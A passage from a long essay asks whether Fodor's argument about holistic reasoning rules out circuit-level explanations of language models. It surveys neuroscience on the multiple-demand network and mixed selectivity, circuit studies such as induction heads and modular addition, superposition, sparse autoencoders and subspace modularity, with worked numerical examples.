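In this picture, everything a person has learned has already helped shape the slope, so it affects where the ball rolls without her having to search for relevant beliefs or call them to mind. Horgan and Tienson call this morphological content, meaning information contained in the system's standing form. Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking doesn't arise, because the system doesn't go through the beliefs one by one.

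One of Horgan and Tienson's examples is a basketball player deciding whether to pass. She takes into account the positions and speeds of nine other players, the score, the clock and who has been shooting well. She couldn't rank these considerations in advance, since any of them may outweigh the others on a given night. For this reason, Horgan and Tienson expected psychological laws to be "soft", meaning that they have exceptions that adding more conditions would not remove.

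Horgan and Tienson deny that a network must have an algorithm for updating its beliefs just because it runs on an ordinary computer. They would agree that there is an algorithm for updating its nodes, but a program can update every node by multiplying and adding without containing any rule of the form "if you believe this and this, conclude that".

The second step is the weak point. It rested on Fodor's arguments about global properties and on programmers' failure to write common sense down as rules. Fodor never showed that people do more than approximate these properties, and approximating them may be tractable. The programmers' failure shows that such rules are hard to write by hand, but the rules may still exist. In 1996 nobody had a network that could reason about any subject, so nobody could look for the rules inside one. Large language models now reason this way with a fixed amount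 of arithmetic for each token they process, and no programmer wrote the rules. Horgan and Tienson can take some credit for that. Whether training has built rules that programmers missed is an empirical question.

If they were right, a researcher could trace every multiplication in a network and still find no description of its reasoning much shorter than the network itself. This is the closest precursor to the claim that general reasoning is too holistic for circuits. But their conclusion is about rules, and a system that is hard to capture in rules may still have parts that can be studied separately. For example, two networks with no connections between them form one system with one landscape. However smooth and hard to capture in rules that system's motion is, a researcher could still study each network alone. An argument against circuits would have to show that the landscape can't be divided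 in this way.

### A general system with an address

Fodor expected a general system to have no fixed place in the brain. The neuroscientist John Duncan found evidence against this. In 2000 he and Adrian Owen compared brain-imaging studies of five different demands, including novelty, conflict between responses and holding more items in memory. The activity clustered in the same few areas of the frontal lobes. Duncan later called these areas, with others in the parietal lobes, the multiple-demand network.

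Averaging scans across people can make separate areas look like one, because brains differ slightly in layout. Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher dealt with this in *Broad Domain Generality in Focal Regions of Frontal and Parietal Cortex* (2013) by analysing each of 40 participants separately. They used seven tasks, each with an easier and a harder version, including arithmetic, remembering locations and suppressing a habitual response. Across the tasks, the same small patches of an individual's brain were more active during the harder versions. Some of these patches lay right next to others that respond only to language.

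Activity alone doesn't show that a region is necessary. For that, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues turned in 2010 to 80 patients with localised brain damage. They estimated how far each patient's fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had fallen since the injury. The amount of damage inside the multiple-demand regions predicted the loss, and damage elsewhere did not. In 2018 Woolgar, Duncan, Facundo Manes and Fedorenko separated these regions from the neighbouring language areas. Damage to the multiple-demand network again predicted the loss of fluid intelligence, while damage to the language areas predicted trouble with producing words. That is awkward for Carruthers, if language is what joins the modules' outputs together. (Researchers have since looked for counterparts of both networks inside language models.)

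Fodor could fairly answer that these are the wrong tests. A typical fluid intelligence puzzle includes all the information needed to solve it, so it requires little of the open-ended search through memory that he had in mind. The multiple-demand network may control attention and effort while other regions supply the knowledge. But Fodor had also cited the lack of any known brain region for general thinking as evidence for his view, and that evidence no longer holds.

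### Mixed neurons

Brain scans can't show how such a region works inside, because the smallest patch that a scanner normally measures contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Two tasks might use different neurons in the same patch.

In *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2013), Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 237 individual neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two pictures in sequence and then had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to particular combinations rather than to one picture or one task. For example, a neuron might respond to a certain picture only when it came second and the monkey had to reproduce the sequence.

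Such cells look like a mess, but they are useful. Suppose that a is 1 in the recall task and 0 otherwise, that b is 1 for a red picture and 0 otherwise, and that the right response is to move when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of a and b, compared with a threshold, gives the right answer in all four cases. Add a neuron that responds only to the combination, ab, and a simple sum does it:

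a + b − 2ab.

As the neurons cover more of these combinations, their joint activity fills more dimensions, and a later cell can learn more responses by taking a weighted sum of that activity. If the 24 conditions are spread across as many dimensions as possible, a single weighted sum can separate them into any two groups, and there are over 16 million ways to divide them. The monkeys seemed to depend on this, because the number of dimensions fell when they made mistakes, even though the team could still read from the activity which pictures they had seen.

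He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list mixed selectivity alongside polysemanticity, the tendency of artificial neurons to respond to several unrelated things, as a problem that neuroscience shares with interpretability. The comparison is only partly apt. If neurons just add variables together, a change of coordinates can separate them. But when a neuron responds to a combination of variables, part of its response cannot be reduced to the separate variables by changing coordinates.

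It is still unclear how widespread this mixing is. In 2019 Junya Hirokawa, Adam Kepecs and colleagues found that neurons in another frontal region, in rats, fell into distinct groups, many of them tied to a single decision variable. A population of mixed neurons can also be orderly as a whole. In 2020 Silvia Bernardi, Fusi and colleagues reported recordings from monkeys that switched between two sets of rules. They trained a linear decoder to tell which set was in force using only some of the pictures, and it also worked on the pictures left out of its training. The population therefore represented the rules in force along a direction largely independent of the picture, even though it also carried many combinations. This suggests that a general-purpose system can occupy a definite place and have thoroughly mixed neurons, while some of what it represents still separates cleanly along directions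 that don't correspond to single neurons.

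## Circuit research from 2020, and how the argument applies to it

Rigotti and Fusi's team could record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex. Researchers studying an artificial network can read all of its activations and weights and change any of them. From 2020, several groups used this access to look for circuits, starting with behaviours that seemed simple enough to trace from beginning to end.

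### Curves, dogs and cars

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Their clearest example was a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Each neuron has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and these weights lie along a curve, so the neuron adds up the evidence for a short piece of curve at each point. It has negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. To check this account, the team set the weights by hand, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

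Another circuit recognises dogs' heads. One pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and both feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

The car circuit was less tidy. One neuron detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its receptive field with windows at the top, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This early example of superposition worried the team because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

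Olah and colleagues accepted that a statement about a circuit is much narrower than a statement about a whole model. They thought researchers could, with enough effort, break the broader statements down into narrower ones. If Fodor's argument applies to networks, researchers can't do this for general reasoning.

### Induction heads

The first well-known circuit in language models follows a simple rule, which is to predict "B" after "A B … A". It uses two attention heads. The first, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the next position. The second, called an induction head, uses that information at the second "A" to find the token that followed the first "A", and copies it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) stressed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the rule works whatever A and B are, even if they are random tokens.

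"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which it measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The paper tracked 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed just as this ability rose sharply. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

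Most researchers use "in-context learning" differently, to mean the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this ability in 12 models with up to seven billion parameters. It depended mainly on heads whose output encodes the task as a vector, rather than on induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did little more harm than removing random heads, as long as the researchers spared those that also encoded the task. Induction heads still matter for repeated patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), two small models without induction heads fell to chance on synthetic sequences. But induction heads don't seem to be the general learning mechanism that Olsson and colleagues had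 hoped for.

### A circuit for names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a more complicated behaviour in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It gives the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

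The circuit consists of 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where. At the end of the sentence, other heads read this record and steer a last group, the name movers, away from "John", so that they copy the remaining name to the output. The record identifies the name mostly by its position. Changing the position disrupted the answer badly, while changing the name at the same position had little effect.

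On its own, the circuit scored within 0.46 points of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. Other tests went less well. Removing all the name movers lowered the score by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A search for the most damaging removals found sets of heads whose loss affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 points.

The team also left the MLPs in place, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. By their count, the circuit uses 1.1% of the possible head-position pairs but includes 18% of the model's heads. The task itself needs far fewer components. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer that solves a purely symbolic version of it with two heads.

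### Addition on a clock

The most complete early explanation was of a network that did only one task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Clocks add modulo 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network learned to add in the same way on a clock with 113 hours.

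It first turns each number *a* into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number called a frequency, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. The attention and MLP layers then combine the angles for *a* and *b* using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer *c* a score that is approximately a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

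over five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

With a single frequency, the correct answer would be hard to pick out. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost a full turn of the clock. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the two scores rules it out.

The network's performance fell to chance when the team removed the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed all the others. The details of the circuit depend on training, however. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same sums.

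### Were these modules?

Some of these circuits are much like Fodor's modules. A curve detector handles one kind of input and can use only a small patch of the image. It can't use anything the network computes later, such as that the picture shows a car. The network for modular addition is encapsulated in a more trivial sense, because it was trained only on addition.

Much of the narrowness of the circuit for names came from the prompts. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates in which almost the only information relevant to the answer is which name appears twice. Some of the circuit's parts are induction heads, which are not specific to this task. *Test, then Route* (2026) found a similar overlap in a newer model, Gemma-3-4B, where three of the ten heads that move names also help the model follow conditional rules given in the prompt.

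An irrelevant sentence can mislead the circuit. Wang and colleagues added a sentence saying that Mary had a good day, which repeats her name but doesn't affect who receives the drink. The model then preferred the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time, up from less than 1%.

Induction heads fit Fodor's scheme least well. They work on any subject and can copy a token from anywhere earlier in the text. But their basic rule uses very little information about that token, only what came before it.

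The early successes were mostly with narrow behaviours, or with behaviours that the researchers had made narrow by their choice of prompts. We would expect this if Fodor's "First Law" were true, but also if researchers in a new field started with easy cases.

### The argument against circuits

Applied to circuits, Fodor's reasoning becomes:

1. General reasoning is isotropic and Quinean.
2. Circuit methods can explain an ability only if a few stable, separable parts produce it.
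3. Isotropic and Quinean processes have no such parts.
4. So circuit methods can't explain general reasoning.

The first premise matters here only if language models can reason in this way. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested them on a version of the frame problem. The prompt gives the model the role of a city guide and lists ten facts, including a broken-down car, flowers in bloom and a building that could collapse at any moment. The model must decide which facts affect the route to the library. It must then revise the route because a path has closed and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

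Oka gave the task five times to each of 13 models and scored the answers out of 60, with points for selecting relevant information and for adapting to the changes. Several commercial models from 2024 and 2025 scored consistently high, while the results of the small open models varied. Fodor could fairly object that the prompt gave the models only ten facts to consider, whereas his robot had to search everything it knew. Research is a better test because nobody lists the candidate facts in advance, and leading models now produce original results in mathematics. This makes the premise reasonable to grant, though it doesn't prove that the models' reasoning is Quinean, since a good approximation might be enough.

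The second premise is roughly true of circuit methods as researchers practise them, but it is less clear that explanation in general needs few parts. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies a system's parts, how they affect each other and how they are organised. A car engine has hundreds of parts, and mechanics understand it. But Millière and Buckner also point out that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless for explaining what it does in a particular case.

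Most of the argument's weight rests on the third premise, and a single attention head is enough to put part of it in doubt.

### A worked attention head

A long report on an old house might begin "The beam over the stove is painted", mention thousands of words later that the porch is Victorian and the step is worn, and end "so the house dates from". Consider a hypothetical attention head in the first layer, where each key depends only on its own token. Each key is a pair of numbers measuring how much the word indicates age and how much it concerns colour, in that order. The query at the end of the report is (1, 0), so it matches words that indicate age and gives no weight to colour.

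The head multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds the products to get a score. The softmax step then raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total. (Real heads first divide the scores by the square root of the key's length.) Leaving out the rest of the report, the result is:

| Word | Key | Score | e to the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| painted | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.0 | 9% |
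| Victorian | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.4 | 67% |
| worn | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.7 | 24% |

In another version of the report, the first sentence is "The beam over the stove is medieval", and the key for "medieval" is (3, 0). The rest of the report is the same.

| Word | Key | Score | e to the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medieval | (3, 0) | 3 | 20.1 | 67% |
| Victorian | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.4 | 24% |
| worn | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.7 | 9% |

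The attention head now takes most of its output from a distant word whose position it almost ignored before, even though its weights are the same. A longer report would require more multiplications but no more weights. In GPT-2 small, one head's matrices contain about 200,000 numbers, less than 0.2% of the model's parameters.

A small, fixed mechanism can give any word in a text the chance to affect the outcome, so access to the whole text doesn't imply a dense mechanism. However, while any content can reach an attention head, the head's matrices determine which properties count as a match.

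Real models contain heads that work in a similar way. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B a list of objects and then asked it to find the fruit. A small set of heads, mostly in the middle layers, produced queries that matched fruit. When they copied these queries into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list, the model chose the fruit in that list instead about 86% of the time.

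The same heads did almost as well when the request was for a person's profession, at 84%, but their score fell to about 50% for nationality and 4% for words that rhyme. They also had little effect when the question came before the list, because the model then relied more on marking each item as a match or not when it appeared. A few heads can therefore apply many different tests to new material, but they don't handle every test or every format.

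Attention also copies what it finds. Fodor had objected that a node in a network, unlike a written symbol, can't move to a new context and remain the same. Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names by passing the vector at a name's position through each head's matrices. The name was among the model's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So "Mary" can move from the start of a sentence to the end, still be recognisable as "Mary", and have an effect there that it didn't have before.

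### What the example leaves open

The third premise also covers Quinean processes, but the example provides much less evidence about those. The weights in an attention head depend on the whole text, because every score contributes to the total that the head divides by. But that total doesn't measure how well a set of beliefs fits together.

In a text of 1,000 tokens, one attention head in a transformer scores about 500,000 pairs of positions, and later layers can combine the results. That might be enough to approximate the kind of coherence that Pinker's networks settle into, but it doesn't show that any model does so, or that only a few parts would be involved.

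Relevance is also built into the example. The query matched words about age because whoever made up the numbers put the 1 in the right place, much as the person at the search engine chose "banana" and "mandolin". In a real model, training has to find the right numbers.

Researchers can explain how this happens in very simple cases. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer as it learned to form an induction head. They proved that the transformer's weights could change in only 19 independent directions during training, and found that three of these accounted for the head's appearance. But an induction head only has to match a token with an earlier copy of itself. Their theory doesn't address the much harder problem of learning that fossils bear on the age of the Sun.

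Even without a theory of how training finds the right matches, a researcher could still explain how a trained model uses them.

### How circuits could fail

Even if the third premise is false in general, circuits could still fail to explain language models. The two ways of failing would produce different experimental results.

If the mechanism were dense, circuits would fail even on a single prompt. Ablating almost any part would do some damage, and faithfulness would remain low until the circuit included nearly the whole network. This would have to hold for every way of dividing the network that researchers tried, because a process that involves most neurons may involve only a few directions. Researchers would also have to allow for backup heads.

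If there were no general circuit, each prompt would have a small, faithful circuit, but that circuit would fail on many other prompts. As researchers added new kinds of problem, the list of parts they needed would keep growing, whereas with a general circuit it would level off.

A high faithfulness score can't settle this second case. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, and searched for one circuit for both. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as high as the scores of the circuits they found for each task separately. But the separate addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the separate box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit was largely the two separate ones put together.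 A faithful circuit for "reasoning" could likewise be several narrow circuits combined.

The team then tested whether circuits transferred between variants of the same task, such as sentences with two names and sentences with three. They counted a circuit as transferring if it did about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. They did so for all nine pairs in the sequence-copying task, but for only three of 21 in the task with Mary and John.

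This is weaker evidence against general circuits than it looks, because the failures were mostly partial. Transfer worked in only one direction in 86 pairs and failed in both directions in seven. Even in those seven, the two circuits typically shared about 60% of their connections. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections, so two chosen at random would share about 5% of theirs.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) shows how circuits can share parts and still differ. The researchers traced a separate circuit for each prompt about Mary and John, and in GPT-2 small the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. Both groups used the same name mover head. When the right name came second, the head received a signal that roughly meant "second item in a pair". When it came first, the head relied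 on more general cues about the sentence's structure. Comparing only the heads would miss this difference, because it lies in the directions the head reads from the residual stream.

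## Superposition from 2022 and the search for separable parts

Feature directions would be easy to find if each neuron stood for one feature, but most neurons in language models don't seem to. A network with such neurons can still have separable parts, so these neurons alone don't show that its reasoning is holistic. Its features may lie along directions that don't line up with neurons, and it may also store them in superposition, with more features than dimensions.

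### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a tiny network whose features they had made up themselves. The input x is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to recover the original:

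h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions, b adds an adjustable offset, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

The network had five features to represent and only two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time (80% sparsity), it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

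Each feature's direction has length one and neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so a feature with value 1 also produces a reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, on each of its neighbours. This effect is called interference. The table gives the readings before the offset and ReLU for features A to E, in order around the pentagon.

| Feature | Only A active | A and C active |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.19 |
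| B | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only A is active, the network can remove the errors. ReLU removes the negative readings, and an offset of −0.31 removes the readings for B and E. The offset also lowers A's reading to 0.69, which longer directions can partly make up for. When A and C are both active, they nearly cancel, and the strongest reading is for B, which is inactive. With the same offset, only B would still have a positive reading.

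The pentagon works when each feature is rarely active. If each is active 10% of the time, two or more are active together on only about 8% of inputs. If each is active half the time, that figure rises to about 81%, and the pentagon would be useless.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension, so two features can overlap far less than 0.31. The number of features a layer can use still depends on how later layers read them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost quadratically with the number of active features, while solving an optimisation problem for each input needs a width roughly proportional to that number.

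Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be "noisily simulating" much larger, sparser networks in which every feature has its own neuron, though they added that it was very unclear how much of the toy model carries over. If they are right, neurons that respond to several features are evidence against a dense mechanism, because superposition is only useful when most features are inactive on any given input. Such neurons are not evidence against the third sense of holism, since each input could still use a different handful of features.

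### Learning a dictionary

If a larger sparse network is hidden in the smaller one, researchers can try to recover it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations, x, as a combination of a few features from a long list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The list f says how active each feature is, and the columns of W₂ are the features' directions. In the basic version, training minimises

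‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in f).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most features to zero. Many newer versions instead keep only the few most active features. For example, *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 40,960 features for each layer of a Gemma model, or 16 per dimension, and lets 64 be active at a time.

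A transcoder uses the same two equations, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore imitates what the layer does instead of describing what the layer contains, as an autoencoder does. That makes transcoders useful for attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another.

The dictionary may contain several features where a researcher would expect one, which is known as feature splitting. Sometimes the split features have different functions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and favour green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the second did not affect that answer, but it changed the model's colour code for green to the code for blue.

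However, the training objective doesn't guarantee that a split is meaningful. It rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, which a dictionary can achieve without matching the features the network uses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this on a network whose true features are known by design. The autoencoders had exactly as many entries as there were true features, but their directions scored only 0.365 to 0.469 for similarity to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Transcoders did better on every measure.

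Some standard tests of autoencoders are also too easy. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well on several of these tests as fully trained ones.

### What the dictionaries miss

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows why the high scores autoencoders often get for reconstructing a layer can be misleading. In many models, a few very large activations put most of a layer's variance along a single direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance, so an autoencoder gets a very high score just by reproducing it.

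Their autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance in this model, but it left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The two figures are consistent because the variance outside that direction is only about 0.11% of the total, and a third of that is about 0.04%. Across the models they tested, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was between 12% and 33%. Removing that direction before training cut the error by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the others. These dictionaries were fairly small, with four features per dimension, so larger ones might miss less.

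The features also vary between training runs. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match when Delisle and Tan trained a second autoencoder from a different random start. Most of the mismatch came from the dominant direction, which each autoencoder reconstructed from different features. Once they removed that direction, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred, depending on the model. Among all the features in an autoencoder, the share stayed between 44% and 68%.

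That counts against treating the dictionary as the definitive list of a network's parts, but it is weaker evidence against the network having parts at all. Delisle and Tan cite work in which individual features often did not recur, but the subspaces they spanned largely recurred.

Many of the features that do recur are individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, features that closely matched a single neuron typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. In a million-feature transcoder trained on one layer of a Gemma model, only about 22,000 features recurred in a second run. That is close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480, which counts each neuron twice, once for positive and once for negative activity.

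They also compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to small input changes. Features that matched neurons accounted for almost all of the agreement between the two. On addition in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing what such features contributed cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and the features that didn't match neurons had no strong effect.

So neurons may be better units than researchers had feared, which fits the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. But this holds mainly for a neuron's strongest activations. At weaker ones, neurons still respond to a mixture of things. Some concepts also need several neurons. A Gemma model represented the colour red with three neurons that each had other meanings, and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner features. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that dictionaries can resolve superposition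 among the neurons of a single layer, and they aren't sure that the model uses the extra concepts that transcoders find.

### Turning the axes

A neuron can respond to several things without any superposition. Suppose that two neurons do two jobs, tracking the motion of some dots, m, and their colour, c. Their activities are

n₁ = (m − c)/√2 and n₂ = (m + c)/√2.

Later layers can recover m as (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and c as (n₂ − n₁)/√2. If m is 6 and c is 2, silencing the first neuron changes both readings to 4, so both jobs suffer. Silencing the second also damages both. Someone who tested only individual neurons would conclude that the network can't do one job without the other.

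Rotating the axes by 45° gives one axis that carries only m and another that carries only c. Silencing the first removes the motion signal and leaves the colour signal at 2. If the two signals weren't in perpendicular directions, no rotation could put each on its own axis, because rotations preserve angles. A general linear map could, since it can also stretch and shear the space.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested for separation by neuron, by rotation and by linear map. They mainly used 256-neuron recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. For each pair of tasks, they trained a transformation to find one subspace sufficient for the first task and another sufficient for the second, with a remainder for everything else. They then silenced each subspace while the network ran.

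They were looking for a double dissociation, a standard that comes from the study of brain damage. One injury impairs the first ability and spares the second, and another injury does the reverse. Their score is

smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss,

measured in accuracy, with negative results counted as zero. In one experiment, ten networks saw moving, coloured dots and had to report either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. These are the average accuracies with a linear map, where guessing would give 50%.

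| Silenced | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger unintended loss is 3.6, which gives a score of about 0.28. Separating these networks by neuron or by rotation gave scores close to zero.

The main experiment used networks trained on 11 tasks at once, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus neurons, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh neurons, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. An earlier study had found groups of specialised neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

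| Separation by | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks look completely unmodular when examined neuron by neuron. But a rotation that leaves the network's computation unchanged reveals two subspaces that an experimenter can damage fairly independently. Computations can therefore share neurons and still be separable, so the mixed neurons that Rigotti and Fusi's team found in monkeys don't prove that the monkeys' computations are inseparable.

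In the networks that judged motion and colour, Saha and colleagues checked whether their maps were so flexible that they could separate anything. Maps trained on the real answers scored 0.261, compared with 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers and an average of 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching. They also removed the single direction that best predicted the motion signal. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, which shows that a direction can carry information the network doesn't depend on.

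The limits matter more for reasoning. The team chose the two tasks in the table because they share no computation. When it paired comparing two stimuli with making the same comparison after a delay, the best score in tanh networks was 0.000. Two tasks that shared only part of their computation reached 0.002. Softplus networks did little better, at about 0.05.

We should expect low scores here even if the networks were built from distinct parts. If the delayed task uses the comparison machinery plus a memory, every part that serves the immediate task also serves the delayed one, so silencing it would impair both. The test therefore can't distinguish a shared part from a network without distinct parts. Different kinds of reasoning very likely share a good deal of machinery, so a two-way split is the wrong test for them. The remainder in the motion and colour experiment raises the same problem,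 since silencing it impaired both tasks about equally.

Saha and colleagues studied image and language models by measuring retrieval instead of damage. For language, they looked for one subspace that places sentences with the same grammar close together and another that does this for sentences with the same meaning. On a scale where 0 means that neither subspace has an advantage at its own task, separating GPT-2 XL by neuron scored 0 for both grammar and meaning, while a linear map scored 0.95 and 0.79. Content and artistic style separated in the same way in most of the image models, but not in the ResNets. These results concern what the models represent, and don't show that a model can lose one ability and keep the other. The experiments also didn't test reasoning.

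### Taking the weights apart

Subspaces of activations describe what passes through a network, but its weights do the computing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, half of them researchers at the company Goodfire, tried to divide up the weights directly. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the input points along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows superposition.

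A matrix can be split into such pieces in infinitely many ways, so the training objective is designed to favor a useful split. The pieces should add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter on any given input. The network's output should also stay the same when any combination of the pieces that supposedly don't matter is partly or completely removed.

The last requirement matters when two pieces cancel each other out. Removing both does no harm, so both would look unnecessary in a simple ablation, but removing either one alone would change the answer. To catch such cases, Bushnaq and colleagues use adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal does the most damage. Training then adjusts the pieces to withstand that removal.

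The unneeded pieces must also be harmless in any combination. Otherwise, a decomposition could contain a special piece for every training example, each giving the right output on its own example and ignored everywhere else. Such a list would look exactly like evidence that no general circuit exists, although it would reveal nothing about the network. With this requirement, explanations of two separate inputs should add up to an explanation of both.

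The team applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. This gave them about 10,000 pieces in use. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, mattered at any one position in a text. Many of the pieces were easy to interpret. Some attention pieces were spread over several heads, including a pair that together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be".

The evidence against a dense mechanism is how well the model works with so few pieces. The 2.1% alone is not independent evidence, because the training objective penalises any piece that matters. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they assume the point in dispute from the start, namely that each input uses only some of a network's mechanisms, because otherwise nobody could divide the network into functional units.

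The pieces marked as mattering reproduce the full model's performance only moderately well. The full model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was 2.71. With only those pieces left in place, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, which the model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. With random partial removals of the other pieces, the loss was 2.84, which the model had reached after 27% of its training.

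Resistance to attack was also limited. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a measure where 0 means identical. After 320 steps the difference was 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly irrelevant pieces greatly affect the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance may be too strict a requirement, because an attacker can combine tiny amounts of interference from idle circuits in ways that would never occur in normal use. That seems reasonable, but they admit they don't know how much resistance is enough.

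### Networks trained to have small circuits

One way around the difficulty is to train a less tangled network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a team at OpenAI started with dense networks and forced more and more of the weights to zero during training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others.

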